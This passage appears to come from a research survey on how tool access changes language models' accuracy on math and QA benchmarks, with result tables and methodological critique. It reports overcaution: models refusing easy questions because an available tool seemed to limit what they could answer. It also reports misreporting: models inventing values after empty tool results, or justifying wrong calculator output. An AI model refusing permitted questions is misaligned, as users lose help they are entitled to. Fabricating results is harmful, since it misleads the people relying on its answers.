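A question can also need a tool for some parts and not for others. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) puts these mixed tasks in a separate category from tasks that require a tool and tasks the model can do from its own knowledge. If a model makes five calls on a mixed task, a single label for the whole task doesn't show which calls were unnecessary.

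Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a model should use an external tool only when it can't complete the task reliably by reasoning over what it already has. This standard doesn't depend on the price of a call. In its simplest version, the model estimates its chance of succeeding unaided and calls a tool if that chance is below a chosen threshold.

With a threshold of 95%, the simple version can lead to different choices from the cost rule. A model that is right 96% of the time unaided would skip a nearly free call that raised its accuracy to 99.9%, even if a mistake would be very expensive. A model that is right 60% of the time would call a tool that lowered its accuracy to 55%, because the simple version doesn't account for how well the tool works.

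Wang and colleagues defend the standard partly by arguing that a model won't get better at tasks it could do itself if it hands them over. That is a reason to limit calls during training, when the model is learning from its attempts. A deployed model with fixed weights and no memory of past tasks learns nothing from working unaided, so the argument is not a reason for it to avoid a call that would help.

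## The same questions answered with and without tools

The cost rule depends on how much a tool changes a model's accuracy. Researchers measure this by giving a model the same questions with and without the tool. The results show whether access to the tool helps, but not whether a shorter solution would have been even better.

### Losses on easy questions, gains on hard ones

In April 2026, Zeng and colleagues compared sixteen models with and without a Python interpreter on the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set and 60 from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. For each model, they used the eight-attempt test from the previous section to separate simple questions from complex ones. The model then made eight more attempts with the option of using the interpreter.

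The table gives the GSM8K results for nine of the models. SimpleTIR-7B and ReTool-32B are open models that researchers trained to use an interpreter.

| Model (year of release) | Simple: without → with | Complex: without → with | Calls per question: simple, complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 99.3% → 95.0% | 11.2% → 17.0% | 0.10, 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 98.0% → 86.5% | 11.9% → 62.9% | 0.86, 0.88 |
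| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 71.0% → 72.8% | 23.4% → 68.5% | 0.44, 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 99.3% → 94.2% | 9.0% → 20.1% | 0.98, 1.26 |
| GLM-4.6 (2025) | 95.2% → 90.2% | 26.1% → 54.5% | 0.09, 0.10 |
| SimpleTIR-7B (2025) | 89.9% → 96.9% | 19.3% → 52.7% | 1.20, 1.83 |
| ReTool-32B (2025) | 98.1% → 91.8% | 13.0% → 12.2% | 3.09, 2.90 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 99.2% → 97.6% | 8.1% → 10.3% | 0.56, 0.92 |
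| Llama-3.2-3B (2024) | 88.6% → 39.4% | 23.2% → 8.9% | 0.70, 0.58 |

On simple questions, fourteen of the sixteen models were less accurate with the interpreter. GPT-5.2 lost 4.27 percentage points, Gemini 3 Pro lost 11.49, and Llama-3.2-3B lost 49.15. The exceptions were Claude Haiku 4.5, which gained 1.86 points, and SimpleTIR-7B, which gained 7.07. On complex questions, thirteen models were more accurate with the interpreter, led by Gemini 3 Pro, which gained 51 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which gained 45. ReTool-32B and two Llama models were less accurate with it on both kinds of question.

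Most models called the interpreter about as often on simple questions as on complex ones. The six commercially hosted models averaged 0.53 calls per simple question and 0.58 per complex one. On AIME, the difference was larger for some models. DeepSeek-V3.2 made 3.12 calls per simple question and 5.50 per complex one, while GPT-5.2 made fewer calls on complex questions (0.47) than on simple ones (1.33).

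### How much of this is chance

Sorting questions by only eight attempts can create differences that aren't real. Suppose a model gets a question right exactly half the time and the tool has no effect. Its eight attempts without the tool will average 61% correct if they place the question in the simple group and 31% if they place it in the complex group. Eight new attempts with the tool will average 50% in either case. The tool will therefore seem to lower accuracy by 11 points on a simple question and raise it by 19 on a complex one.

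This happens only if the unaided score comes from the same attempts used to sort the questions. Zeng and colleagues appear to have used the same attempts for both. They describe only one set of eight unaided attempts per question, and they use an average over eight attempts both to sort the questions and to report unaided accuracy.

The distortion comes mostly from questions of medium difficulty. A question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time averages 90.02% when it is placed in the simple group, so chance barely changes the score on a set of easy questions. Combining the two groups removes the distortion, because it then doesn't matter which group a question was in. Zeng and colleagues give the group sizes for fifteen of their models, which is enough to calculate each model's accuracy on all of GSM8K.

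| Model | Simple questions | Complex questions | All questions: without → with | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,260 | 59 | 95.3% → 91.5% | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,123 | 196 | 85.2% → 83.0% | −2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 360 | 959 | 36.4% → 69.7% | +33.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,276 | 43 | 96.3% → 91.8% | −4.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 1,205 | 114 | 89.2% → 87.2% | −2.1 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 1,173 | 146 | 82.0% → 92.0% | +10.0 |
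| ReTool-32B | 1,270 | 49 | 94.9% → 88.8% | −6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,274 | 45 | 96.1% → 94.6% | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,092 | 227 | 77.3% → 34.2% | −43.2 |

Thirteen of the fifteen models still do worse with the interpreter, so the sorting does not explain the losses on GSM8K. Eleven of them lose between 1 and 10 points, and the two Llama models lose 25 and 43.

The largest gains are harder to trust. Without tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 36% of GSM8K right, less than half the score of the far weaker Llama-3.2-3B. Gemini 3 Pro scored 85%, also below the 96% of the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The grading software may have missed correct answers in an unexpected format. If the models formatted their answers differently when they had a tool, some of their gain on complex questions came from formatting rather than calculation.

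Tool calls alone probably don't explain these changes in accuracy. GPT-5.2 lost 4.27 points on simple questions while making 0.10 calls per question, so at most one attempt in ten included a call. If the calls alone caused the loss, at least 43% of those attempts must have gone from right to wrong because of a call, which is hard to believe for grade-school arithmetic. More likely, something about having the tool available lowered accuracy even when GPT-5.2 didn't use it. GLM-4.6 gained 28 points on complex questions, also with 0.10 calls per question, so its calls can account for at most 10 of those points. Chance probably explains part of the rest, because the complex group included only questions with unaided scores of 37.5% or lower (26% on average), and some of those scores were probably low by chance.

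AIME has fewer questions, and more of them are of medium difficulty, so chance affects its results more. GLM-4.6 lost 15.8 points on its 15 simple AIME questions, although it made only 0.07 calls per question, and gained 3.6 points on the 45 complex ones. Its accuracy over all 60 questions fell only from 30.8% to 29.6%. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell further overall, from 80.2% to 70.0%, while SimpleTIR-7B rose from 14.2% to 36.7%. GPT-5.2 dropped from 99.75% to 52.25% on its 50 simple questions, far more than chance could produce.

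At least one of the AIME figures can't be right. ReTool-7B had only one simple question, and its accuracy on that question without tools is reported as 56.93%, but eight attempts at one question can only give a multiple of 12.5%.

### Results by level of unaided accuracy

Zeng and colleagues also made a comparison that avoids the sorting problem. They had models answer each question 1,024 times without tools, grouped the questions by the share of right answers, and used eight separate attempts to measure the scores with tools. For a question that a model gets right half the time, the typical error in measured accuracy is about 1.6 points with 1,024 attempts, compared with about 18 points with eight.

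The interpreter helped Qwen3-8B most on questions the model got right 20% to 40% of the time unaided, and began to hurt at about 80%. ReTool-32B gained most in the same range and began to lose accuracy at about 90%. Gemini 3 Pro gained most between 10% and 30%. The interpreter helped Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, up to about 70% and hurt it above that. Three weaker models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B) lost accuracy with the interpreter at every level of unaided accuracy.

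Some of this pattern is unavoidable because a score near 100% can barely rise. The models in the main analysis scored above 90% on more than half of the questions. The levels also mix two tests of very different difficulty, and some contain few questions, with at most five in one level for Qwen2.5-32B.

Models didn't make fewer tool calls as their unaided accuracy rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per question when its unaided accuracy was above 90%, but often made none when it was below 20%, where it had the most to gain. The 2.2 average conflicts with the 0.56 calls per simple question in the first table. Zeng and colleagues also report 2.2 calls per question for GSM8K alone, with an accuracy of 86.1%, compared with the 94.6% calculated above. The two runs probably used different set-ups, and Qwen3-8B was less accurate in the run with more calls.

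### Opposite results for the same model

Two studies of the same model on the same benchmark can disagree about whether tools help. In February 2025, Qian and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, on GSM8K. It got 82.3% right without tools and 83.2% with them. When Zeng and colleagues tested it, its accuracy fell from 84.6% without tools to 59.3% with them. In both studies the model could choose whether to run code. It made 2.53 calls per question in Qian's study and only about one in Zeng's, so a larger number of calls can't explain the drop. The cause may be the instructions, the format of the calls or the way the software returned the results.

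GPT-4o-mini, also from 2024, improved with tools in one study and got worse in another. Huang and colleagues found that it solved 28 more of 300 hard MATH problems when it had SymPy functions and a planning procedure. Qian and colleagues gave it code, web search and a way to question the user, and its accuracy on 400 problems adapted from MATH fell from 73.0% to 54.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy on the same problems barely changed, from 79.5% without tools to 79.25% with them, but it made only 0.27 tool calls per problem, compared with 2.55 for GPT-4o-mini. Of the five open models in that test, only Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, improved with tools.

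In a preliminary study, Qian and colleagues measured how often Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, called tools they didn't need. On GSM8K, Llama made unnecessary calls on 66.2% of questions and Mistral on 30.3%. Mistral's rate is lower partly because it answered only 50.6% of the questions correctly without tools. Of the questions each model could answer unaided, Llama called a tool on about 80% and Mistral on about 60%. Mistral's overall accuracy still rose to 55.3% with tools, so a model can make many unnecessary calls and still benefit from having tools.

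They also tested two agent systems, XAgent and AgentGPT, which use OpenAI's GPT models to plan and carry out tasks. They picked 50 GSM8K questions that don't need tools and told the systems to use tools only when necessary. XAgent made 44 calls and AgentGPT made 16. Of XAgent's calls, 35 went to its file system, for things like saving results that nobody needed, and only 7 ran Python. In one example, AgentGPT called a code-writing tool after it already had the answer. The systems took about ten times as long as GPT alone. Because none of the questions needed tools, the test could show wasted calls but couldn't measure any benefit from using tools.

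### Harder problems and exact algebra

The strongest results in favour of algebra software come from difficult problems. In October 2025, Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with SymCode, a method in which the model is prompted to write its whole solution as one Python script using SymPy. The script includes checks, such as a test that a length is positive. An extended version sends any error message back to the model so it can repair the script.

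Each cell in the table gives accuracy with prose, then with SymCode, then with SymCode and repairs. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 MATH problems, and OlympiadBench contains problems from national and international olympiads.

| Model (year of release) | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (2025) | 93.4%, 90.8%, 91.4% | 63.2%, 76.8%, 80.0% | 51.6%, 61.7%, 65.0% |
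| GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | 88.4%, 90.4%, 93.2% | 22.4%, 35.2%, 38.4% | 11.6%, 18.3%, 21.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B (2024) | 61.2%, 64.4%, 68.8% | 34.4%, 31.2%, 36.8% | 20.0%, 25.0%, 31.7% |

The largest gain without repairs was 13.6 points, for GPT-5-nano on OlympiadBench. The gain was 8.8 points when compared with Tree of Thoughts, a method in which the model explores several lines of reasoning in prose and drops the weaker ones. On the easier MATH-500, GPT-5-nano did slightly worse with code than without it. On OlympiadBench, code helped most in combinatorics and geometry and least in algebra, where the models already did well in prose.

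GPT-OSS-20B's scores when reasoning in prose look too low. It solved 88.4% of MATH-500 to Llama 3.2's 61.2%, but only 11.6% of AIME to Llama's 20.0%. A limit on answer length, or something else unrelated to mathematical ability, may have lowered its scores. SymCode solutions averaged 699 tokens and step-by-step solutions 2,991, so a length limit would have favoured code.

In a further test on AIME, the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time. GPT-5-nano's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.7% without repairs, and to 58.5% when the checks were also removed. When they also replaced SymPy with ordinary numerical Python, it fell to 48.3%, slightly below the 51.6% for prose. The test had only 60 problems, so the first two drops are about two problems each and the last is about six. In this case the benefit came from exact algebra and the checks around it, since writing a program without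 them was no better than writing prose.

Code also changed the kinds of mistakes that GPT-5-nano made on AIME. With Tree of Thoughts, 41.4% of its errors were in arithmetic and 34.5% were in logic. With SymCode, 56.2% came from misinterpreting the problem and 31.3% from misusing SymPy or Python functions.

SymCode requires a model to write a program for every problem, so these results don't measure how well a model decides when to use code.

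### Replacing the tool with one that returns nothing

A model given a tool receives new instructions and has to follow the function-calling protocol before it can benefit from a result. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) separated the effect of the result from the effects of these other changes. They gave six open models a calculator, an equation solver and 336 MATH-500 problems with numeric answers, then repeated the test with tools that answered every call with "no information". Each score is an average over five wordings of the instructions, and they did not sort the problems by the models' scores.

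| Model (year of release) | No tools | Working tools | Empty tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 82% | 82% | 79% |
| Phi-4 (2024) | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 56% | 30% | 20% |
| Gemma-3-12B (2025) | 85% | 86% | 84% |
| Mistral-Small-24B (2025) | 77% | 68% | 65% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 80% | 64% | 65% |

Four of the six models were less accurate with working tools than without tools. When the tools returned nothing, every model except Llama scored within 3 points of its score with working tools. Most of the loss therefore came from the surrounding set-up, which included a limit of six calls and 1,536 tokens per problem. The tools' results raised Llama's score by 10 points, but the set-up lowered it by 36.

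The same six models scored much higher when they had a tool that could answer the whole question. On multiple-choice questions about molecules, such as how many non-hydrogen atoms a compound contains, they scored 46% to 57% without tools and 75% to 100% with them. In the mathematics test, the calculator and equation solver returned only intermediate values, and the models still had to choose the right calculation and combine the results.

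An irrelevant tool can do even more damage. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 easy questions in ten subjects for *When Tools Get in the Way* and paired each subject with a tool that could not answer its questions. For example, models had to find indefinite integrals with a tool that computed only definite ones. Six models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without tools and 63.5% with the irrelevant tool available.

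Results varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025) fell from 99.4% accuracy without tools to 23.4% with a tool available, although it called the tool on only 7.8% of questions. It could identify an anemometer, an instrument for measuring wind speed, when it had no tools, but when it had a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from the same year, fell from 99.8% to 65.6%. Llama 3.3 70B (2024) fell from 94.8% to 38.0% and called the tool on 76% of questions. GPT-OSS-20B lost only 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast (2025) answered every question correctly with the tool available. Each model attempted each question only once per condition, but the three large drops are far too large to be due to chance.

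These failures were mostly refusals and misdirected calls on questions the tool wasn't meant for, so the figures don't apply to a calculator on an arithmetic problem. They do support the suspicion about GPT-5.2 on GSM8K that an available tool can lower accuracy even when the model doesn't call it. Counting only unnecessary calls would have missed most of Flash-Lite's failures.

### Taking the calls away

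Another approach is to take a model that normally uses tools and block its tool calls. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two open systems from 2025 that write code to examine images and do calculations. They also trained a separate model to reason without tools, using data from the same source as DeepEyesV2's. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved without them by DeepEyesV2 itself, the separate model, or both. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

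That comparison favours the versions without tools, since a problem counts as solved if either of them gets it right. Comparing DeepEyesV2 with and without tools is fairer. Among the problems on which it called a tool, it was right both times on 52.3% and wrong both times on 29.0%. It was right only with tools on 9.3% and only without them on 9.4%. The gains and losses nearly cancel out, a pattern that random variation between two attempts would also produce. In one case, a system that had to name the material of a glove in a photograph wrote code that loaded and displayed the same photograph, without enlarging or cropping it, and then answered.

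Preventing tool calls can also lower accuracy. *When2Tool*, a test of whether models call tools appropriately, labels each task as needing a tool or not, and the labels are the same for every model. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) describes an attempt to suppress calls by Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, by adjusting its internal activations. At one setting, the rate of tool misuse fell from 80% to 43%, but accuracy also fell, from 81% to 73%. On tasks where the intervention prevented a call, answering without the tool significantly lowered accuracy, so some of the calls labeled unnecessary were evidently useful to this model.

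### Models from 2026

Almost all of these comparisons, including those published in autumn 2026, use models from 2025 or earlier. Developers' announcements of newer models don't always include scores both with and without tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, gives only with-tools results for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, but without matching scores for the models working without tools, these figures can't show how much the tools contributed.

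*Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of results on the test of the same name, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The tools included web search and code, and the model could use up to three million tokens, so the 7.9-point gain combines the effects of looking up facts, running calculations and having more tokens to work with.

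The SageMath study by Snopov and Magai is more informative about mathematics. Every model in it did better with tools, including GPT-5.5, from 2026. But its problems were research-level, and the losses in the older comparisons appeared mainly on easy problems.

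## Why access to a tool can lower accuracy

Giving a model a tool adds new instructions and a fixed format for requests, as well as the tool's results. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduced these one at a time to find out which of them lowers accuracy.

### Adding one component at a time

The experiment used Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini, all from 2025, on 500 GSM8K questions. Each question came in five versions: the original, and four with extra sentences that were on topic but no help, such as facts about a different person. This gave 2,500 trials per model in each condition. The only tool was a calculator. The four main conditions were:

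1. **Plain reasoning.** The model solves the problem step by step, without a tool.
2. **Tool-style format.** The prompt has the format of function calling, but there is no tool.
3. **Empty tool.** The model can make calls through the function-calling protocol, but a dummy replaces the calculator and returns nothing useful.
4. **Working tool.** The calculator returns real results.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
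|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 85.44% | 91.40% | 90.72% |
| Tool-style format | 84.84% | 78.56% | 86.76% |
| Empty tool | 30.64% | 50.92% | 48.84% |
| Working tool | 52.08% | 75.76% | 76.60% |

Subtracting each row from the next gives the effect of each component. For Qwen3-4B, the format cost 0.60 percentage points, the protocol with empty results cost another 54.20, and real results won back 21.44:

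−0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44 = −33.36.

The calculator did help, but only compared with a calculator that returned nothing. Qwen3-32B lost 15.64 points overall and GPT-4.1-mini lost 14.12.

The losses were much smaller on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The models had a calculator and tools for searching sentences, reading them and comparing values. Qwen3-4B lost 2.47 points, Qwen3-32B lost 1.12 and GPT-4.1-mini lost 0.62. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one bad step in a GSM8K calculation makes every later step wrong, while a model can often answer a HotPotQA question from partial evidence or from memory.

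### The effect of distracting text

Zhang and colleagues' results for the original GSM8K questions don't support their description of the losses as a weakness that appears when a question contains distracting text. The last column of the table below averages the four versions with extra sentences.

| Model | Original questions: plain → with calculator | Loss in points | Loss with distracting text |
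|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91.0% → 51.2% | 39.8 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% → 77.6% | 16.4 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.2% → 75.4% | 17.8 | 13.2 |

Access to a calculator lowered all three models' accuracy more on ordinary questions than on questions with distracting text, so the loss does not depend on that text. The loss was smaller with the distracting text because the extra sentences lowered accuracy without the calculator by 3 to 7 points but hardly changed accuracy with the calculator.

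### What the empty calculator measures

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop from the second condition to the third to the function-calling protocol. However, they instructed models with the calculator to use it for all arithmetic and not to do any calculations themselves. A model that follows those instructions cannot finish the problem when the calculator returns nothing. Part of Qwen3-4B's 54-point drop may therefore have occurred because the model followed the prompt or was misled by a useless result.

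If the empty results themselves lowered accuracy, the loss attributed to the protocol and the gain attributed to the tool would both be too large, because both are measured from the same low score. For example, if the empty results caused 15 of the 54.20 points lost, the protocol would account for a loss of only 39.20 points and the working calculator for a gain of only 6.44. The net change would still be −32.76 points.

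That sum doesn't depend on the empty condition, so it's the safer figure to use. It is −32.76 points for Qwen3-4B, −10.16 for GPT-4.1-mini and −2.80 for Qwen3-32B. For Qwen3-32B, the tool-style format lowered accuracy by 12.84 points, which is most of the total loss, although the separate figures make the protocol look like the main problem.

Other experiments suggest that the effect of an empty result depends on how the software presents it. Five of six models scored within 3 points of their scores with working tools when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave them tools that returned "no information". The difference was 21 to 28 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The ban on mental arithmetic could explain the contrast, though the models and problems also differed.

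Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call tools that returned nothing usable. With a prompt typical of deployed systems, none of the model's replies were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 8.1% were dishonest, such as by inventing a value, when the tool returned an empty result marked "ok". Only the tool could have supplied the answers in that test, so it doesn't measure how often a model would fall back on doing the arithmetic itself. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) also found that models have the most trouble with failures that produce no error message.

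A wrong tool result can lower accuracy more than an empty one. In *Tools Fail* (2024), models with a broken calculator fell as much as 47% below their best accuracy without a calculator. They tended to copy the wrong number and make up a justification for it.

### Reasoning before the call

Zhang and colleagues also sorted by type the failures that occurred with the working calculator. The most common type, a solution with too few successful calculator steps to complete the calculation, accounted for 58% of Qwen3-4B's failures, 70% of Qwen3-32B's and 51% of GPT-4.1-mini's. In the problem about Natalia's clips, a model would fail this way if it calculated 48/2 = 24 for May and gave 24 as the total, leaving out the 48 clips from April.

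In another condition, the calculator returned the correct final answer no matter what the model typed. Qwen3-4B then scored 89.20% and Qwen3-32B scored 93.40%, slightly better than with plain reasoning. These two models could evidently make a call and report the result, so their trouble was mostly in deciding what to calculate and when to stop. GPT-4.1-mini scored only 82.24% even with this calculator.

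A model may send a calculator an incomplete calculation because it hasn't worked the problem out first. Fan (2026) isolated this effect in *Capacity, Not Format* with a function that only received the model's answer. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of 100 hard MATH problems when it could write freely. When it had to respond with a function call, it wrote no reasoning before the call and solved 10%. When it could reason in one turn and submit its answer in the next, it solved 59%.

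Requiring answers in JSON, a structured text format that many tool calls use, had a similar effect when the format left no space for reasoning. GPT-4o solved about 56% of the problems in free text, 17% when it had to return JSON containing only an answer, and 59% when the JSON had a field for reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues' prompts differ in a similar way. For plain reasoning, they told the model to write out its calculation before anything else. For the calculator, they asked for a final reply with the answer first and a brief explanation after it. The model could still have reasoned before calling the calculator, but it didn't have to. So the comparison changed both whether the model had a calculator and how much it was encouraged to think.

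The size of the format effect varies between models. On the hard MATH problems, a long JSON template did not change Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy, but it lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's from 88.7% to 52.5%. Most of Haiku's loss came from a limit of 2,048 tokens, and with 8,192 tokens its accuracy reached 84.0%. On GSM8K, the template changed the accuracy of each of the four models Fan tested by at most 4 points.

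*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that structured formats lowered the average accuracy of all six open-weight models tested, including a loss of 5.8 points for Qwen3-32B. Three newer closed models, including Haiku 4.5, gained 1 to 3 points. Most of the open models' loss came from being asked for a format, and software that forced them to follow it added less. The format effect could explain part of Qwen3-32B's 12.84-point loss on GSM8K, but it is too small to account for the 40 points that Qwen3-4B lost with the calculator on the original questions.

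Less written reasoning doesn't always mean lower accuracy. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B used 31% fewer reasoning tokens with tools and lost 4.13 points of accuracy in mathematics. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a related model for programming, used 43% fewer tokens and gained 10.47 points. The paper attributes the gain to the Coder model's better ability to turn code results into sound numerical reasoning. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), by contrast, Qwen-2.5-7B took an inefficient and wrong path on an AIME problem after it got a Python tool, which the paper attributes to a lack of training with the tool. This is closer to an overcomplicated solution than most failures in this section, but it is only one example.

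### Questions gained and questions lost

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the calculator helped models solve problems they couldn't solve alone. They picked out the trials that a model got right with the working tool and wrong with the empty one. The models had also solved most of these with plain reasoning, from 89.6% for Qwen3-4B to 95.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers conclude that most of the tool's apparent benefit was redundant.

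These percentages would be high even if the calculator helped at random, because plain reasoning solved 85% to 91% of all the trials. The HotPotQA results are more informative: without tools, GPT-4.1-mini solved 87% of all HotPotQA trials but only 56.1% of those where working tools helped, so the tools did more for questions it found hard. The 56.1% figure comes from just 57 trials.

Comparing plain reasoning directly with the working tool is simpler and avoids the problem with the empty results. These counts follow from the published accuracies and shares of failures.

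| Model | Right only with the calculator | Right only without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 117 | 951 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69 | 460 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 408 |

With access to the calculator, each model lost at least six correct answers for every one it gained. There was little room to improve, since Qwen3-4B had only 364 wrong answers without it and GPT-4.1-mini had 232. A calculator can help more on problems with harder arithmetic.

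### A gate that asks for another call

Zhang and colleagues tried to recover some of the losses with a small classifier called G-STEP. When a model is about to give its final answer, G-STEP uses features of the conversation so far, such as the model's reasoning and the last tool result, to estimate the chance that the model should continue. If that chance is at least 5%, the system prompts the model to check its work and make another tool call. The researchers trained the classifier on earlier trials, mainly those in which the model had failed with the calculator but succeeded without it.

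A second version of the gate also prompts the model to reason in words before the next call. The table shows accuracy on 250 GSM8K questions that were not in the classifier's training data, again with five versions of each question.

| Model | Calculator | With gate | With gate and reasoning | Plain reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50.64% | 69.12% | 74.88% | 82.64% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.28% | 77.04% | 77.44% | 91.20% |

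The better version recovered 76% of Qwen3-4B's loss and 23% of Qwen3-32B's. GPT-4.1-mini gained only 0.64 points, about 5% of its loss. On HotPotQA, where the losses were already small, the largest gain for any model was 1.79 points, and Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with either version.

In every case, plain reasoning was still more accurate than the gated system. When the model fails with the calculator, the gate makes it use the calculator more, even though the gate's training labels identify questions that the model could solve without one. A natural use of these labels would have been to train a classifier that sends such questions back to plain reasoning, which would also save calls, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. Qwen3-4B gained a further 5.76 points from reasoning in words, which fits the idea that the calculator set-up had left too little reasoning before each call.

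### When a model doesn't answer at all

In most of the GSM8K failures, the model attempts the problem and gets it wrong. When Paturi and colleagues paired easy questions with irrelevant tools, the model often declined to answer instead.

Indefinite integrals were among the worst-affected subjects. A typical question asks for the integral of x², which is x³/3 + C and takes one line. The median model answered 37% of these questions correctly when it had a tool that computed only definite integrals, such as the integral of x² from 0 to 2. The median was 38% for basic geography and 91% for units of measurement. In every subject, at least one model answered all 50 questions correctly, so the questions could still be answered when the tool was available.

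Unneeded calls explain at most half of the accuracy loss in the Gemini Flash models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 76 points but called a tool on fewer than 8% of questions, so at least 68 of those points came from questions where it made no call. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure is at least 20 of 40 points. Llama 3.3 70B called the tool on 76% of questions, so misdirected calls could account for all of its loss.

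Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat a tool's purpose as a limit on what they are allowed to answer. To test this, they told the models in the prompt that tools are optional and don't restrict their general knowledge, and that they should answer directly if the tool isn't suitable. They also measured the effect of this instruction on matching questions that did need the tool.

| Model | Easy questions, unneeded tool: before → after | Questions that need the tool: before → after |
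|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4% → 64.4% | 78.8% → 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4% → 93.8% | 98.6% → 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6% → 93.4% | 95.4% → 86.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.6% → 95.2% | 84.6% → 79.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0% → 97.6% | 86.0% → 85.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% → 83.6% | 35.0% → 87.2% |

Average accuracy on the easy questions rose from 63.5% to 88.0%, which supports the explanation, although the instruction covers several points, any of which could have helped. With the instruction, however, four models became less accurate on the questions that needed a tool. GPT-OSS-20B, which had little to gain, also called the tool on only 72.4% of those questions, down from 94.4%. But Flash-Lite and Llama improved so much on these questions that the average over all six models still rose, from 79.7% to 88.2%.

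A successful tool call earlier in the conversation was a less reliable remedy. It raised Llama from 38.0% to 65.2% and Flash-Lite from 23.4% to 39.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro each lost a few more points.

A model that declines to integrate x² hasn't chosen a long solution over a short one, so these results aren't evidence of overcomplication. The problem also needs a different remedy, since penalizing tool calls would do little for Flash-Lite, which rarely makes them.

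### Several unneeded tools in mathematics

*ToolMATH* tests a situation closer to ordinary mathematical work. It turns steps from worked MATH solutions into thousands of small Python functions, such as one that lists the common divisors of two numbers. It then gives models a problem and only functions made from other problems. The table shows accuracy on problems with three dependent steps when the functions came from other branches of mathematics.

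| Model (year of release) | No tools | 5 unneeded tools | 50 unneeded tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 83% | 67% | 77% |
| Llama 3-8B (2024) | 30% | 14% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B (2024) | 53% | 78% | 78% |

Five unneeded tools lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini and Llama, but fifty did less harm, possibly because a larger selection is more likely to include a useful one by chance. Qwen did much better with unneeded tools than with none. In the tool conditions, the model also wrote a plan first and reasoned between calls, which may have helped Qwen more than the tools did.

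Some of *ToolMATH*'s other figures for weaker models are inconsistent. With five unneeded tools from the same branch of mathematics, GPT-4o-mini's reported overall accuracy is 49.8%, which is higher than both its reported accuracy on problems where it called a tool (40.8%) and its reported accuracy on the rest (39.7%).

Changing the tools barely affected the accuracy of stronger models. With the five unneeded tools from the same branch, Claude 4.6 scored 97.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 98.9% and GPT-5 99.0%, all within 0.6 points of their scores with the right tools. Claude called an unneeded tool on 15.2% of problems, Gemini on 17.6% and GPT-5 on 0.3%.

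## What records of tool use show about reasoning and cost

To see how a model used a tool, researchers study the full record of each attempt, including the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Comparing final answers shows only whether access to the tool helped. Some records show the model reaching a correct answer through a numerical search instead of an argument, and some show it calling a tool only to repeat a calculation it had already finished.

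### A numerical search in place of a derivation

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) uses the term *tool-induced myopia* for a fault in which a model with a tool limits its reasoning to what the tool can compute. The model may test many cases instead of proving a general claim, leave out steps, or stop as soon as the code prints a plausible answer. A model that uses code for a precise calculation and still gives the derivation doesn't have this fault.

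Their main example asks for the smallest value of

a/(b³ + 4) + b/(c³ + 4) + c/(d³ + 4) + d/(a³ + 4)

for non-negative numbers a, b, c and d that add up to 4. The answer is 2/3, for instance at a = b = 2 and c = d = 0.

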